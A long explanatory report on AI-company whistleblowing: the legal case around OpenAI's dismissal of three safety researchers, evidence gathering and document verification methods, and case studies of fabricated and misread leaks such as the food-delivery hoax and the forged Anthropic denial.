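Balesni has called the three dismissals pretextual, but the researchers would not have to prove that in a California court. They could win even if they had broken a rule, as long as their protected reports contributed to the decision and OpenAI couldn't show that it would have fired them for the breach alone.

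### Applying the test to OpenAI

The researchers would first have to identify something they did that the law protects. Their contacts with METR and Greenblatt probably don't qualify, because existing law doesn't protect disclosures to "private third parties or the press", as Charlie Bullock of LawAI put it (quoted by Nolan). Bullock added that he had no firm opinion on the dismissals because he didn't know what the three had shared.

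Their internal complaints are a more promising basis for a retaliation claim. Balesni discussed his proposal with a board member and a senior executive, and Korbak warned colleagues that METR would not get enough access. Section 1102.5 can protect an internal report even when reporting is part of the employee's job. But the report must concern a suspected violation of the law, and no law clearly forbids a company from building a model whose reasoning is hard to read. The researchers would have a better argument if they could show that OpenAI departed from its published safety framework, since that can breach SB 53.

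They could also argue that SB 53 protected them for reporting a danger. All three worked on safety or alignment teams, so they may well be covered employees. They would still need to have reported a specific catastrophic danger, and a worry about where model design is heading may be too general. The House Democrats' letter, citing *The New York Times*, describes a more concrete warning that two OpenAI employees gave executives months before the Hugging Face attack. They warned that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Someone fired for a warning like that would meet the requirement more easily, especially if the company had promised such monitoring.

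If the researchers get past this step, they must show that a protected report contributed to the decision. OpenAI knew their views. Balesni had posted Greenblatt's proposal in a Slack channel that included Pachocki, and Korbak had written publicly, "I'm quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does." Korbak believes the company fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. The dismissals came soon after both these arguments and the leak inquiry, so the timing fits either account. The number of critics among those dismissed suggests retaliation more strongly than the timing does, although people looking for a leak about monitoring would question the staff who worked on it.

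It would help to know what happened to the other people the security team questioned. If they had used Signal in the same way but never criticised the company, and had kept their jobs, the researchers' case would be much stronger. If OpenAI had also fired non-critics for similar conduct, its account would be more convincing.

At the last step, OpenAI would have to support its claim of a "breach of trust" with the rules, the messages and testimony from the people who made the decision. This may be easy if Korbak or Balesni sent an outsider the design of an unreleased model. It will be difficult if OpenAI's case rests on a messaging app and an email that Wang opened by accident, especially since the company has said it is "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes. The court would also have to consider each researcher separately, so one could win while another lost.

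On the public evidence, the researchers' main legal difficulty is showing that they made a protected report. They would face this difficulty even if OpenAI had fired them for their criticism.

### Whether the dismissals were fair or wise

Bullock also pointed out that a dismissal may be lawful without being right. A company can treat an employee unfairly without retaliating against her, for instance by punishing her for breaking a rule nobody had explained. The researchers wrote that OpenAI was still developing its internal policies during the Hugging Face investigation, and that Korbak thought he was following them. A warning would have been enough if he misjudged an unclear boundary, but if he knowingly sent out a secret design, he didn't need a written policy to know that this was wrong.

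The timing also looks bad for OpenAI. Koch dates the firings to two days after the company's president, Greg Brockman, signed the White House accord. Koch and his co-authors see a contradiction between promising to share information with evaluators and firing people for allegedly doing so, but there is none if the researchers shared something OpenAI had never agreed to release. A company that gives outside evaluators access may even need stricter rules about secrets. But it also needs employees willing to talk to those evaluators, and OpenAI has fired its main technical contact for METR without publicly explaining what he did wrong.

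### Two earlier dismissals

In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch and raising child-safety concerns. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, report that OpenAI denied any connection and accused her of "sexual discrimination against a male employee", which she denies. A court could test that accusation by hearing from the male employee and checking how OpenAI had handled similar complaints. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch say almost nobody could prove that her firing was retaliation. This seems too pessimistic if she reported a violation of the law, because once she had shown that her report contributed to the firing, OpenAI would have to prove its own explanation. She would find it much harder to base a claim on an objection to a lawful product.

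Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal in April 2024 resembles the October cases more closely. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported at the time that OpenAI had fired him and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner, who had worked on the Superalignment team, said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. He also claims that OpenAI really fired him for taking security concerns to the board. According to Zvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, OpenAI told him exactly which act he was fired for, and this made the company look worse. Zvi speculates that the experience might have influenced how OpenAI handled the October dismissals.

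There may be a pattern in these cases, as many critics believe, but they remember the cases in which OpenAI fired someone who had criticised it. They are less likely to hear about a critic who kept her job or an uncritical employee fired for leaking. Two of the episodes also involve information allegedly passed to outside researchers, so they might also have happened at a company that punished leaks harshly but didn't care about criticism. To tell retaliation from discipline, somebody would need to compare how OpenAI treats critics and non-critics who break the same rule.

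### The effect on other staff

The researchers say the dismissals have frightened their former colleagues. Korbak told the *Journal* that employees say they are afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. Wang wrote that staff would conclude they "could be next, without being told why". Former employees quoted by Zvi agree that the firings will discourage dissent. OpenAI says it has never fired anyone for raising concerns and that it encourages "spirited and highly critical" debate.

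These reports are plausible but second-hand, and they come from people who are in dispute with OpenAI or have left. Zvi noted that current OpenAI staff had not commented, which might mean that they are afraid, believe the company, or know no more than anyone else. An anonymous staff survey would be better evidence, as would comparing how many safety concerns employees raised before and after October.

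The dismissals could frighten people even if they were justified. An employee who doesn't know what her colleagues did wrong can't be sure she isn't doing it too, so her safest course is to stop talking to evaluators. OpenAI could reduce this fear without discussing the three cases, by publishing clear rules on what staff may tell outside evaluators and which apps they may use. The researchers asked for such guidance in their letter.

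OpenAI has since made agreements with four evaluators, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which will be able to hold discussions with its researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that Apollo may publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. All three dismissed researchers said the new agreements fell short of what Altman had promised.

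### What evidence would settle the dispute

Most of the evidence that could settle the October cases is probably in OpenAI's files. The most useful records would be:

- the rules on outside contact that applied in August and September, and any permission the researchers received
- the documents and surviving messages they sent to METR and Greenblatt
- the investigators' notes, including why they chose these three people and what they found about the others
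- messages between the managers who decided to fire them, especially any from before the leak
- OpenAI's treatment of other employees who used Signal or opened an email by mistake

A copy of a secret model design in a message to Greenblatt would strongly support OpenAI's case. A July message showing a manager looking for an excuse to get rid of Korbak would strongly support his, though to win in court he would still need to have made a protected report. Proof that one of the three had leaked to The Information would justify dismissing that person but not the other two.

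If the researchers sued, a court could order OpenAI to hand over these records. The researchers could also give OpenAI written permission to discuss their cases, which would largely remove its privacy objection, though it could still refuse to reveal trade secrets. A retired judge chosen by both sides could then read the complete files and publish only whether each researcher had broken a clear rule and whether OpenAI had treated other employees the same way.

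## Gathering evidence and checking that it is genuine

Outsiders can't settle the dispute over the OpenAI dismissals because they haven't seen the messages that would show who is right. An insider who wants to report a danger should think about evidence before she speaks. If she offers only her word, a regulator or reporter will have little to check, but if she copies the wrong files, she may lose her job and her legal protection.

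### Notes, hearsay and legal advice

The safest evidence is often a note the insider writes herself. For example, the tester whose company falsely claimed that its model had passed a pathogen test could write down, on the day of the test, the date, the model version, the number of attempts, the result, who else was present and where the company keeps the log. An investigator with legal powers could then demand that log, but could do much less if the tester had written only that the model was dangerous and managers were covering it up.

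She should also keep what she saw apart from what she heard from others. If she ran the test and the model gave dangerous help in 14 of 20 attempts, she knows that first-hand. If a colleague told her that the head of safety had seen the result, that is hearsay, but it is still worth recording with the colleague's name because an investigator can ask him. If she reports both claims with the same confidence and the second turns out to be wrong, people may stop believing the first.

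Notes an insider makes on the day are better evidence than memories she pieces together after losing her job, though she still chose what to write down. The notes can also contain company secrets, so she should ask a lawyer what to record and where to keep it. The Signals Network, a partner of AIWI, advises insiders to get legal help as early as possible, whether or not they want to stay anonymous. A lawyer consulted early can warn her against copying a file before she does it. If she has already copied one, trade-secret immunity may cover showing it to the lawyer, but it won't stop the company from firing her for taking it.

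### What courts let an employee copy

Several American rulings on copying an employer's documents come from cases in which employees were trying to prove discrimination. A court would have to extend these rulings to cover a report about AI safety, but they give some idea of what judges find reasonable.

Kathleen Niswander, an insurance claims adjuster, had joined a class action accusing her employer of discriminating against women over pay. Her lawyers asked for any documents that might help. She admitted that she had none about pay, but sent them claim files containing policyholders' private information, because the files would jog her memory of times when her supervisor had retaliated against her. The company fired her for breaking its privacy policy. It won in the Sixth Circuit's *Niswander v. Cincinnati Ins Co* (2008), a federal appeals ruling that set out six factors for judging whether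 an employee acted reasonably:

- how she obtained the documents
- whom she gave them to
- how confidential they were, and how relevant to her claim
- why she handed them over, for instance in reply to a formal request from the other side
- how far the employer's privacy policy reached
- whether she could have preserved the evidence without breaking that policy

Niswander could simply have made notes of the incidents. The judges added that they would have analysed the case differently if the files had supported her pay claim, or if she had reasonably believed they did.

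Two of the judges disagreed about the sixth factor. Judge McKeague thought that an employee who can preserve evidence without breaking company policy must do so. Judge Gilman, who wrote the main opinion, replied that copying documents might sometimes be reasonable even then, for example when an employee takes them to a lawyer for advice. Gilman's view suits AI cases better, since a note that a model failed a test is much less convincing than the test log.

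How the employee came across a document matters too. The Sixth Circuit contrasted two earlier cases. A Monsanto employee found documents on his work computer that seemed to reveal a plan to push out senior managers, partly because of their age. He gave them to his lawyer, and an appeals court let his retaliation claim go ahead. A McDonnell Douglas employee searched his supervisor's office, copied a file marked as sensitive and showed it to a colleague. He lost in the federal appeals court that covers California.

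Joyce Quinlan, a human resources executive who suspected Curtiss-Wright of discriminating against women, was luckier. She copied more than 1,800 pages without her lawyers' knowledge, including some that contained other employees' salaries and Social Security numbers, but still won in the New Jersey Supreme Court's *Quinlan v. Curtiss-Wright Corp* (2010). According to Mondaq's *New Jersey Supreme Court Reinstates Jury Verdict on Retaliation Claim*, the award came to almost $8.7 million before interest. The court protected her because the company had fired her over her lawyers' use of one document, her boss's performance appraisal, when they questioned him under oath. It did not hold that she was entitled to copy everything she took.

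This distinction is narrow, and an employee who relies on it risks her career, because she can't know in advance whether a jury will think the company fired her for using a document or for taking it. The judges warned that the risk was high.

Copying can also lead to criminal charges. Prosecutors said Ivonne Saavedra, a clerk at a New Jersey school board, took 367 confidential student records, including 69 originals, for use in her discrimination lawsuit. A grand jury indicted her for theft and official misconduct. In *State v. Ivonne Saavedra* (2015), a majority of the New Jersey Supreme Court refused to dismiss the charges because *Quinlan* does not give anyone immunity from prosecution. She could still argue at trial that she had honestly believed she had a right to the records. Justice Albin objected in dissent that a reasonable person could not tell in advance where lawful copying ends.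 His objection is reasonable, because a test that weighs all the circumstances together is hard to apply before copying anything.

The majority thought Saavedra should have used the courts to get her evidence. Even before suing, she could have asked a judge to order the board to preserve documents if she feared it would destroy them. That is a real alternative for someone who plans to sue, but it is less useful to a tester who wants to stop a release that is days away, though the tester can still tell a regulator which file to ask for.

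Under these rulings, the tester is in the strongest position if she copies one log that she saw in the course of her work and that directly contradicts the company's public claim, and gives it only to her lawyer or the Attorney General. Her position would be much weaker if she downloaded a folder of model designs in case something in it proved useful later.

### The recipient's checks

A reporter, regulator or outside evaluator who receives the log should first find out who sent it and whether that person could have seen it. A video call, a staff directory or a message from a work address can show that the tester works for the company, but not that she had access to the log. The recipient can ask how her team names its test runs, or who signs off the results, and compare her answers with another insider's. Correct answers don't prove that the log is genuine, because a real employee can fabricate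 a document and an impostor may have learned the right vocabulary from the company's blog.

The recipient next checks the log's provenance, the record of where it came from and who has handled it. If the tester exported the log herself and sent it directly, only she and the company had a chance to change it. If she got it as a screenshot from a friend of a colleague, several people did. Provenance shows where someone could have altered the log, but not whether anyone did, so a document with no known history may still be genuine.

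The recipient should then look for contradictions inside the document. If the log lists 20 attempts but its summary gives a total of 25, or if it names a model version that did not exist on that date, something is wrong. The error may be innocent, because real companies produce sloppy documents. Consistency is only weak evidence that a document is genuine, since a careful forger will make the figures add up.

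Independent corroboration is usually worth more than any of this. A second person who ran the test can confirm the result, but a colleague who only heard about it from the tester can't. Ten news articles about one anonymous post still count as one source. AIWI's sixteen safety cases involved anywhere from one insider to more than thirty, but the number of people matters less than whether they learned the facts separately. METR's support for the eight people who said OpenAI had cut its testing time added more than another colleague's would have, because METR had worked with OpenAI as an external partner. But some secrets are known to very few people, so a claim may be true even if no corroboration can be found.

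An expert can judge whether the log makes sense. A biologist could tell whether the model's answers would really help a novice, and an engineer could tell whether the test settings are plausible. But neither can tell from the log alone whether the company ran the test. An expert can also wrongly dismiss a genuine document because the company has unusual practices. The recipient should choose an expert who can be trusted with dangerous details, and often needs to share only part of the log.

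The recipient normally goes to the company last, because asking for comment warns it that someone has talked. An admission is strong evidence, as when Meta confirmed that its chatbot policy was real. A denial is much weaker evidence, because a company might also deny a true story. A specific denial, such as "We never tested that version", is more useful because the recipient can check it. By contrast, OpenAI's chief scientist called the story about Astra's reasoning "confused" without making clear which parts he disputed. OpenAI's later search for the source suggests that at least some of the story was accurate, although a company might also investigate a story it thinks is half wrong.

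### Signed emails and timestamps

Some documents carry evidence of their own origin. The most common example is an email with a DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) signature. When a company's mail server sends a message, it computes a short digest of the text and selected headers, such as the sender, date and subject. It signs the digest with a private key that only the company should have, and attaches the signature to the email. The company publishes a matching public key in its domain name records. Anyone with the original email can fetch that key and check the signature. If someone has changed a figure in the signed text, the check fails.

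A valid signature shows that a server with the company's key signed exactly this message, including any attachment that the signature covers. If the tester's manager emailed her the log, the recipient can therefore check the log too. The signature doesn't show that the message is true or that the manager typed it himself, since someone else may have used his account.

DKIM also has practical limits. A screenshot has no signature to check, and an ordinary forwarded copy usually lacks the original signature. Emails that stay inside a company's system may never get a signature. Companies also replace their keys from time to time, so the recipient may need an archived copy of the old public key. If the old private key becomes public, anyone can use it to forge an email that passes the check.

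SHA-256, a cryptographic hash function, turns any file into a string of 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, even a tiny change gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. A recipient who hashes a file on arrival can later show that they haven't altered it.

To prove that a file existed by a certain time, its owner sends only the hash to a timestamping service, so the service never sees the file. The service adds the time, signs the two together and sends back the result. Later, anyone with the file can hash it again and compare the result with the signed hash. If they match, the file existed in exactly that form by that time, provided the service is honest.

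Timestamps could protect the tester if the company fires her in May and claims she invented the story afterward out of spite. Her timestamped notes from March would show that she had already written it down, though she could have invented it in March. A forger can timestamp a fake as easily as a real document. He could also timestamp ten contradictory predictions about a company and reveal only the one that came true, so a recipient should ask what else the source has timestamped.

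### Marks on images and files

C2PA, a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, attaches a signed history to an image or other file. A camera or editing program that supports it records what it did, adds a hash of the content and signs the record. Anyone who opens the file later can check that the signature is valid and that the content still matches. This helps show whether a photo has changed since the camera signed it, but a camera will also sign an unaltered photo of a forged document. Many genuine files have no C2PA record, because the device didn't support the standard or a website removed the record, so its absence is little reason to doubt a file.

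SynthID, developed by Google DeepMind, marks images from Google's AI tools with an invisible pattern that a detector can look for. A reporter used it to check the employee badge of a supposed Uber Eats insider, and Gemini's result indicated that Google AI had made or edited most or all of the image, according to Platformer's *Debunking the AI food delivery hoax that fooled Reddit*.

A positive result is strong evidence that someone used Google's AI on the image, but not quite proof of a lie, because it covers editing as well as generation. An honest employee who used Google's AI to blur her name on a real badge might get the same result. A negative result is much less informative, since a forger can choose a generator that doesn't add the mark.

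### Proving membership without giving a name

Ordinary signatures identify the signer, which many whistleblowers want to avoid. In *How to Leak a Secret* (2001), the cryptographers Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Yael Tauman proposed ring signatures to solve this. They imagined a cabinet member who wants to convince a journalist that a story about the prime minister comes from inside the cabinet, without revealing who leaked it.

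The method needs a public key for everybody in the group. Each public key defines a function that anyone can calculate but only the owner of the private key can reverse. Call these functions *g*₁, *g*₂ and so on up to *g*ₙ for a group of *n* people. The signer then works as follows:

1. She hashes her message. The hash determines a formula *C* that mixes *n* numbers and a random starting value *v* into one result.
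2. She picks a random number *x* for every other member and puts it through that member's function to get *y* = *g*(*x*).
3. She calculates the one value of *y* in her own place that makes the formula come out at *v* again, so that *C*(*y*₁, *y*₂, … *y*ₙ) = *v*. This closes the ring.
4. She uses her private key to reverse her own function and find the *x* that produces that *y*.
5. She sends the message, the list of public keys, *v* and all the *x* values.

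The journalist puts each *x* through the matching public function and checks that the formula gives *v*. Only someone with one of the private keys could have closed the ring, so a member must have signed. But the signer's *x* looks just as random as the others, so the journalist can't tell which member it was. The other members don't have to cooperate or even know about the signature.

AI company employees could use a ring signature only if they had suitable public keys that the recipient could link to real staff. A stolen key would also produce a valid signature. Even a genuine signature shows only that a member of the group signed the message, so the signer could be someone in accounts who has never seen a test log.

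Zero-knowledge email proofs don't need a list of personal keys. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The insider runs a program on her own computer that checks the DKIM signature on an email from her employer and produces a proof of a statement such as "I have an email that this company signed and sent to an address at the company". She sends only the proof, and the recipient checks it against the company's public key without learning her address or reading the message.

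Such a proof shows that somebody has the email, but not that she still works there or that the email was originally hers. Some systems also let her reveal one sentence and prove that it comes from the signed message. This could help her publish a manager's admission without exposing who received it, but she might have left out a next sentence saying that he was joking. The recipient also has to trust that the program tests what it is supposed to test, which few reporters could check themselves.

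### Genuine documents that mislead

Technical tools can help to show that a document is genuine, but not that its contents are accurate. A company's server will sign an email that contains a lie, and a document with a valid timestamp can still contain mistakes.

Even an authentic test log is especially easy to misread, because the version tested may not be the version released. According to AIWI's summary of the *Financial Times* story, OpenAI tested earlier versions of its models rather than the versions it released. A leaked log from such a test might show a dangerous answer that the company had since fixed. The company might equally point to a log in which an early version behaved well, even though the released one did not.

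An internal memo proposing to skip a safety test shows that someone suggested it, but not that the company did it. Final documents can also mislead if the source shares only some of them. If a company ran 50 tests and a source sends only the two worst results, a reader who doesn't know about the other 48 may think the model is less reliable than it is. Two failures may be enough to justify alarm in a pathogen test, but probably not in a test of whether a chatbot gets dates right.

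The recipient should ask what came before and after the document, which model it concerns, and whether anyone later corrected it. A source who won't answer may be hiding the context or protecting herself. One genuine document in a bundle doesn't prove the rest are genuine, because someone may have added a forged page to a real set.

### What a passed check is worth

Recipients should ask both whether a document passed a check and how often a forgery would pass it. Imagine that a newspaper receives 100 documents from supposed AI insiders, of which 30 are genuine, and applies a check that passes 90% of genuine documents. The table shows what happens if the check also passes 10% or 60% of forgeries.

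| | 10% of forgeries pass | 60% of forgeries pass |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine documents that pass | 27 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Forgeries that pass | 7 of 70 | 42 of 70 |
| Share of passing documents that are genuine | 27 of 34, or 79% | 27 of 69, or 39% |

The newspaper can get the same answers from the likelihood ratio, which is how much more often a genuine document passes than a forged one. The rule is:

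odds after the check = odds before the check × likelihood ratio

Before the check, the odds that a document is genuine are 30 to 70, or 3 to 7. In the first case, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9, so the odds become 27 to 7 and the probability that the document is genuine is 27 ÷ (27 + 7), or 79%. In the second case, the ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5, so the odds become 4.5 to 7 and the probability is 4.5 ÷ (4.5 + 7), or 39%.

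The check works equally well on genuine documents in both cases, but in the second it raises the newspaper's confidence only from 30% to 39%. A photo of a staff badge may once have been closer to the first case, because making a convincing fake took some skill. If anyone can now generate a convincing fake in seconds, such a photo is closer to the second.

A second check can help a great deal if it is independent of the first. If the newspaper applies two independent checks, each with a likelihood ratio of 9, the starting odds of 3 to 7 are multiplied by 81, so a document that passes both is about 97% likely to be genuine. But the badge adds little to the log if one person could have forged both, since whoever took the trouble to fake one would fake the other.

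Failing a check doesn't prove that a document is forged either. In the first case, 63 forgeries fail, but so do 3 genuine documents. A newspaper that rejected everything that failed would lose those three whistleblowers, one of whom might have an important story. It makes sense to spend less time on documents that fail, but to look again if the alleged danger is grave and easy to check another way.

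These figures are invented, and nobody knows how many submissions are genuine, but the calculation still helps a recipient decide what to do next. A 79% chance that a document is genuine is high enough to justify more phone calls but too low to justify publishing an accusation. It could easily justify a regulator demanding the original log from the company.

### Checking a source without exposing her

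Most checks work better if the source reveals more about herself, but each one gives somebody another chance to identify her. If a reporter asks the tester for a colleague who can confirm her story, the colleague may work out who sent him. If the reporter shows the company an exact copy of the log, the company can look up who opened the log.

AI could make this easier. OpenAI reportedly traces leaks with a custom version of ChatGPT that finds the files or channels containing the published information and lists who had access to them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*. A search like this is especially effective if a story combines facts from several places, because few employees may have had access to all of them.

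The account rests on one unnamed person who spoke to The Information, and it is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anybody this way. AIWI presents the tool as an established fact, which goes further than the evidence. The Decoder adds that OpenAI engineers have presented an internal AI agent that could be used this way, since it can already search Slack and company documents for data analysis. That makes the report more plausible but does not confirm it. According to AIWI, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called for transparency after the story appeared, and legal scholars raised questions under California labour law.

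A company has a legitimate reason to find out who sent a model design to a competitor. But a search tool can't distinguish that person from someone who reported a danger to the press, and it may also flag people who did neither. If 40 people could open a file and one of them leaked it, access alone is very weak evidence against any of them. Investigators then need more intrusive evidence to narrow the list. OpenAI's security officers examined the phones of the three researchers it later fired, according to the *Wall Street Journal* story, also carried by Mint. An innocent employee might reasonably object to having their phone examined.

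Ring signatures and zero-knowledge proofs let a source prove that she belongs to a group without giving her name. But the details that make her story easy to verify often still identify her. A signature that could come from any of 300 employees does little to protect her if she describes a test that only three people ran.

A recipient can at least avoid spreading those details further than necessary. A reporter might confirm the tester's identity himself, tell readers only that she had direct knowledge of the test, and give the expert a short extract instead of the whole log. His readers then have to rely on his judgement, which is a weakness if he has been careless before. A regulator can do better if it has the legal power to demand all the company's pathogen tests from the past year. It can then find the failed one among them without revealing to the company that someone had sent it a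 copy.

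## How fabricated leaks persuade and how they are exposed

In January 2026 a man who claimed to be an engineer at a food-delivery company sent a reporter a fake staff badge and a fake confidential technical document. Someone posing as an OpenAI or Anthropic employee could use the same kinds of evidence, and a reporter would have the same trouble checking it.

### The food-delivery hoax

The hoax began on 2 January, when a new account called Trowaway_whistleblow posted a confession on Reddit about an unnamed delivery app. The poster said the company slowed ordinary deliveries to make priority orders look faster, and charged customers a "regulatory response fee" that paid for lobbying against drivers' unions. His most shocking claim was that the company gave drivers a "desperation score" and stopped showing well-paid orders to those who quickly accepted badly paid ones, because it knew they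 would work for less. According to Fortune (2026), he also claimed that managers called drivers "human assets", and that he was writing from a public library on a throwaway laptop.

The post received 86,000 upvotes, and a screenshot of it on X had more than 36 million views. Casey Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer, asked the author to talk on the encrypted messaging app Signal and got a reply nine minutes later. The author said other news organisations wanted more personal information than he was willing to risk sharing. He offered a photo of his employee badge with the name blurred, then sent a photo of a plausible-looking Uber Eats badge.

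The next morning he sent an 18-page document about the AI system behind the desperation score. It carried the name of an Uber "Behavioral Economics Division", the date 14 October 2024 and a "Confidential" watermark on every page. The document fooled Newton at first because its charts and formulas looked like those in AI papers he had read, and he lacked the technical knowledge to see that they were nonsense. He also admits to some wishful thinking, because he was eager for a scoop.

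The document was suspicious because it supported every accusation in the Reddit post, including those unrelated to the score. It had a long section on evading regulators, and towards the end it described plans to find distressed drivers using Apple Watch data and to listen for crying through their phones. Real evidence is usually less complete. A genuine test log might prove that a model failed a test, but it would be odd if the same log also proved that managers had covered up the failure and lied to the board.

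Newton asked whether any current or former colleague could help him understand the document. "Not really," the man replied. He had already told Newton that other reporters had the document and asked when the story would come out, which put pressure on Newton to hurry. Newton then ran the badge through Google's Gemini, whose SynthID check indicated that Google AI had made or edited most or all of it.

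That alone didn't prove the source was lying, since he might have used Google's AI only to blur his name. When Newton asked for his name and a LinkedIn profile, he answered "Thats ok. Bye" and deleted his Signal account a few hours later. He had also failed to suggest anyone who could support his story, and his only proof of employment had probably come from an image generator. Those facts counted against him more than his refusal to give his name, since a frightened whistleblower might also refuse.

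Newton also showed the document to a former engineer at a ride-sharing company, who found various mistakes in it. The engineer said that such companies write up their experiments in narrowly focused papers and don't put sinister plans for exploiting people in writing. The second point is weaker than the first, because companies do sometimes write down things that look too bad to be true, as Meta did in its policy on chatbots and children.

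Engadget's *Viral Reddit post critical of food delivery apps may have been AI-generated* reports that The Verge made its own checks, in which online AI detectors and assistants such as Gemini and Claude flagged both the post and the badge as probably AI-generated. This is weak evidence against the post, because AI systems are unreliable at recognising AI-written text, and an honest insider might ask a chatbot to disguise her writing style. Such a disguise could also explain why the post was in much better English than the author's replies, as Reddit users had noticed.

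Nobody seems to have established who the author was or what he wanted. Alexios Mantzarlis, who co-writes a newsletter about digital deception, told Newton he assumed it was a prank.

### Why the hoax was believable

Delivery companies had done similar things before. Newton mentions that DoorDash had taken drivers' tips and that Uber had used a secret system, Greyball, to evade law enforcement. Los Deliveristas Unidos, which represents delivery workers in New York, told Restaurant Business that the claims "fit a pattern delivery workers know all too well". Uber Eats and DoorDash said that the post was not about them and that they did not do what it described, and DoorDash's chief executive, Tony Xu, denounced it. But people who remembered the earlier scandals had little reason to believe the denials.

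This history was a good reason to investigate the post, but not to believe the document. Under the odds rule for checking documents, past misconduct raises the odds before the check but does not change the likelihood ratio. The forged report's reference to "Greyballing" may have made it look authentic, but anyone could have read about Greyball in the news. A forger posing as an OpenAI employee could likewise mention the old exit agreements or the computing power that the Superalignment team never received. A recipient should give weight only to details that an outsider could not have known and that somebody can check, such as the name of a test run.

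Newton was also impressed by how much work seemed to have gone into the document. For most of his career, he writes, an 18-page technical report would have seemed credible largely because few people would take the time to fake one. An AI model can now produce one in minutes. But forgeries fooled journalists before such models existed. In 2004 the CBS programme *60 Minutes* broadcast allegations about George W. Bush's service in the Texas Air National Guard that turned out to rest on forged documents.

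Jones (2026), in *AI-generated Reddit post shows challenges in detecting fact from fiction*, reports that some news outlets gave the Reddit post's allegations credibility before several journalists exposed the evidence as fake. The Verge, one of the publications that debunked the post, had earlier run an item asking readers which company they thought it was about. After the debunking, Pixel Envy's *A Viral Reddit Post About Food Delivery Apps Was an A.I. Scam* pointed out that the question was still online with no update.

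### The Mythos draft

On 26 March 2026, Fortune revealed that Anthropic was testing an unannounced model called Claude Mythos. The leak was accidental and involved no insider. Anthropic had left a draft blog post about the model, along with nearly 3,000 other unpublished files, in a data store that anyone could search.

*Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the magazine checked the material by asking Alexandre Pauwels, a cybersecurity researcher at the University of Cambridge, to review the files. Roy Paz of the security company LayerX had found them separately. The draft was formatted as a web page with headings and a publication date, which suggested a planned product launch.

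When Fortune told Anthropic what it had found, the company shut off public access to the files. A spokesperson confirmed that Anthropic was testing a new model, called it "a step change" and blamed the exposure on "human error" in setting up the system that runs its blog. That system makes uploaded files public by default.

Finding the files in Anthropic's own data store was strong evidence of where they came from, because a forger would have had to get in and plant them there. Pauwels and Paz could confirm what the files were and where they were stored, but Fortune needed Anthropic to confirm that Mythos existed. That confirmation did not prove every statement in the draft, and outsiders would still have to test the claim that Mythos was far ahead of every other model at hacking.

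### The Claude Code leak and the forged denial

Five days later Anthropic made another mistake, releasing a version of its coding assistant, Claude Code, that included some of the program's internal source code. The next day was April Fools' Day, and by 2 April people were sharing a screenshot that looked like a post from the Claude blog, titled "We Leaked Nothing: An Exercise in Controlled Chaos".

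According to this statement, both leaks were a prank. Anthropic had supposedly written the 3,000 documents as bait, left them unsecured on purpose and filled the source code with invented features. It ended with an apology to the researchers at Cambridge and LayerX who had spent their weekend analysing documents "we wrote on a Thursday afternoon". One X user wrote that Anthropic had "just confirmed" the leak was never real, while a Reddit user posted the full screenshot and asked whether it was true.

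The forger took most of the details from accurate news reports, including the number of documents, the researchers' employers and the codename Capybara. A reader who checked any of these would have found it accurate. The central claim was false, but the date made a prank plausible.

*Leak of Anthropic's "Claude Code" Source Code Was NOT An April Fools'* (Thompson, 2026) describes how the fact-checking site Lead Stories confirmed that the leak was real. It emailed Anthropic, and a spokesperson replied that the company had released internal code because of a packaging error. Lead Stories also pointed out that Anthropic had sent the code-sharing site GitHub a copyright request to take the code down. The request is weaker evidence than the spokesperson's reply, because a company could own the copyright in fake code too.

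For the prank story to be true, Anthropic must also have lied to Fortune in March about testing a new model. By June the company had given Mythos to vetted partners, including the National Security Agency (NSA), according to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*. Anyone can make a screenshot, so the quickest check at the time was to look for the statement on Anthropic's website. Lead Stories did not find out who had made the screenshot of the statement.

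### Five ways to mislead

These cases differ in how much of the material was genuine, and that affects which check is most likely to work. The table adds two more cases, in which most or all of the deception came from true material.

| Type | Case | What was genuine | Most useful check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented insider | The delivery company "engineer" | Nothing known, apart from the industry's history | Ask for an identity or a colleague the recipient can verify |
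| Forged document | The 18-page Uber report | The same | Show it to someone who has worked in the industry |
| Real material altered or mixed with forgeries | Emails from Emmanuel Macron's campaign, 2017 | Some of the emails | Check every item separately, against the originals if possible |
| False denial | "We Leaked Nothing" | The leaks it denied | Ask the company directly, and compare the denial with what the company has done |
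| True quotation without its context | Senator Warner on Mythos, 2026 | The words | Read the whole statement and find out how the speaker knew |

Two days before the final vote of the 2017 French presidential election, Russian military intelligence leaked emails from Macron's campaign. The leak mixed authentic emails with fake ones, and Newton notes that the real ones made the fakes more convincing. A reporter who confirmed three of the emails and then trusted the rest could easily have published a forgery. The timing made this mistake more likely, because nobody could check a large collection carefully in two days.

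A forger can also change a single line of a real document. Suppose a genuine log shows that a model gave dangerous help in 2 of 20 attempts, and the forger changes the 2 to 12. The names, dates and layout are correct, so an expert might notice nothing wrong. Comparing the document with the original would reveal the change, and so would checking it against a digital signature made before the change. But the company may have the only copy of the original, and may have its own reasons for not showing it to a reporter.

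### Senator Warner's remark

On 11 June 2026 Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, argued at a hearing that developers should have to test advanced models before release. He said he had learned from General Joshua Rudd, the head of US Cyber Command, that Mythos had needed only hours, rather than weeks, to get into "almost all of our classified systems". *The Economist* quoted the remark accurately, but over the following weekend social media users turned it into "NSA confirms a breach" without forging anything.

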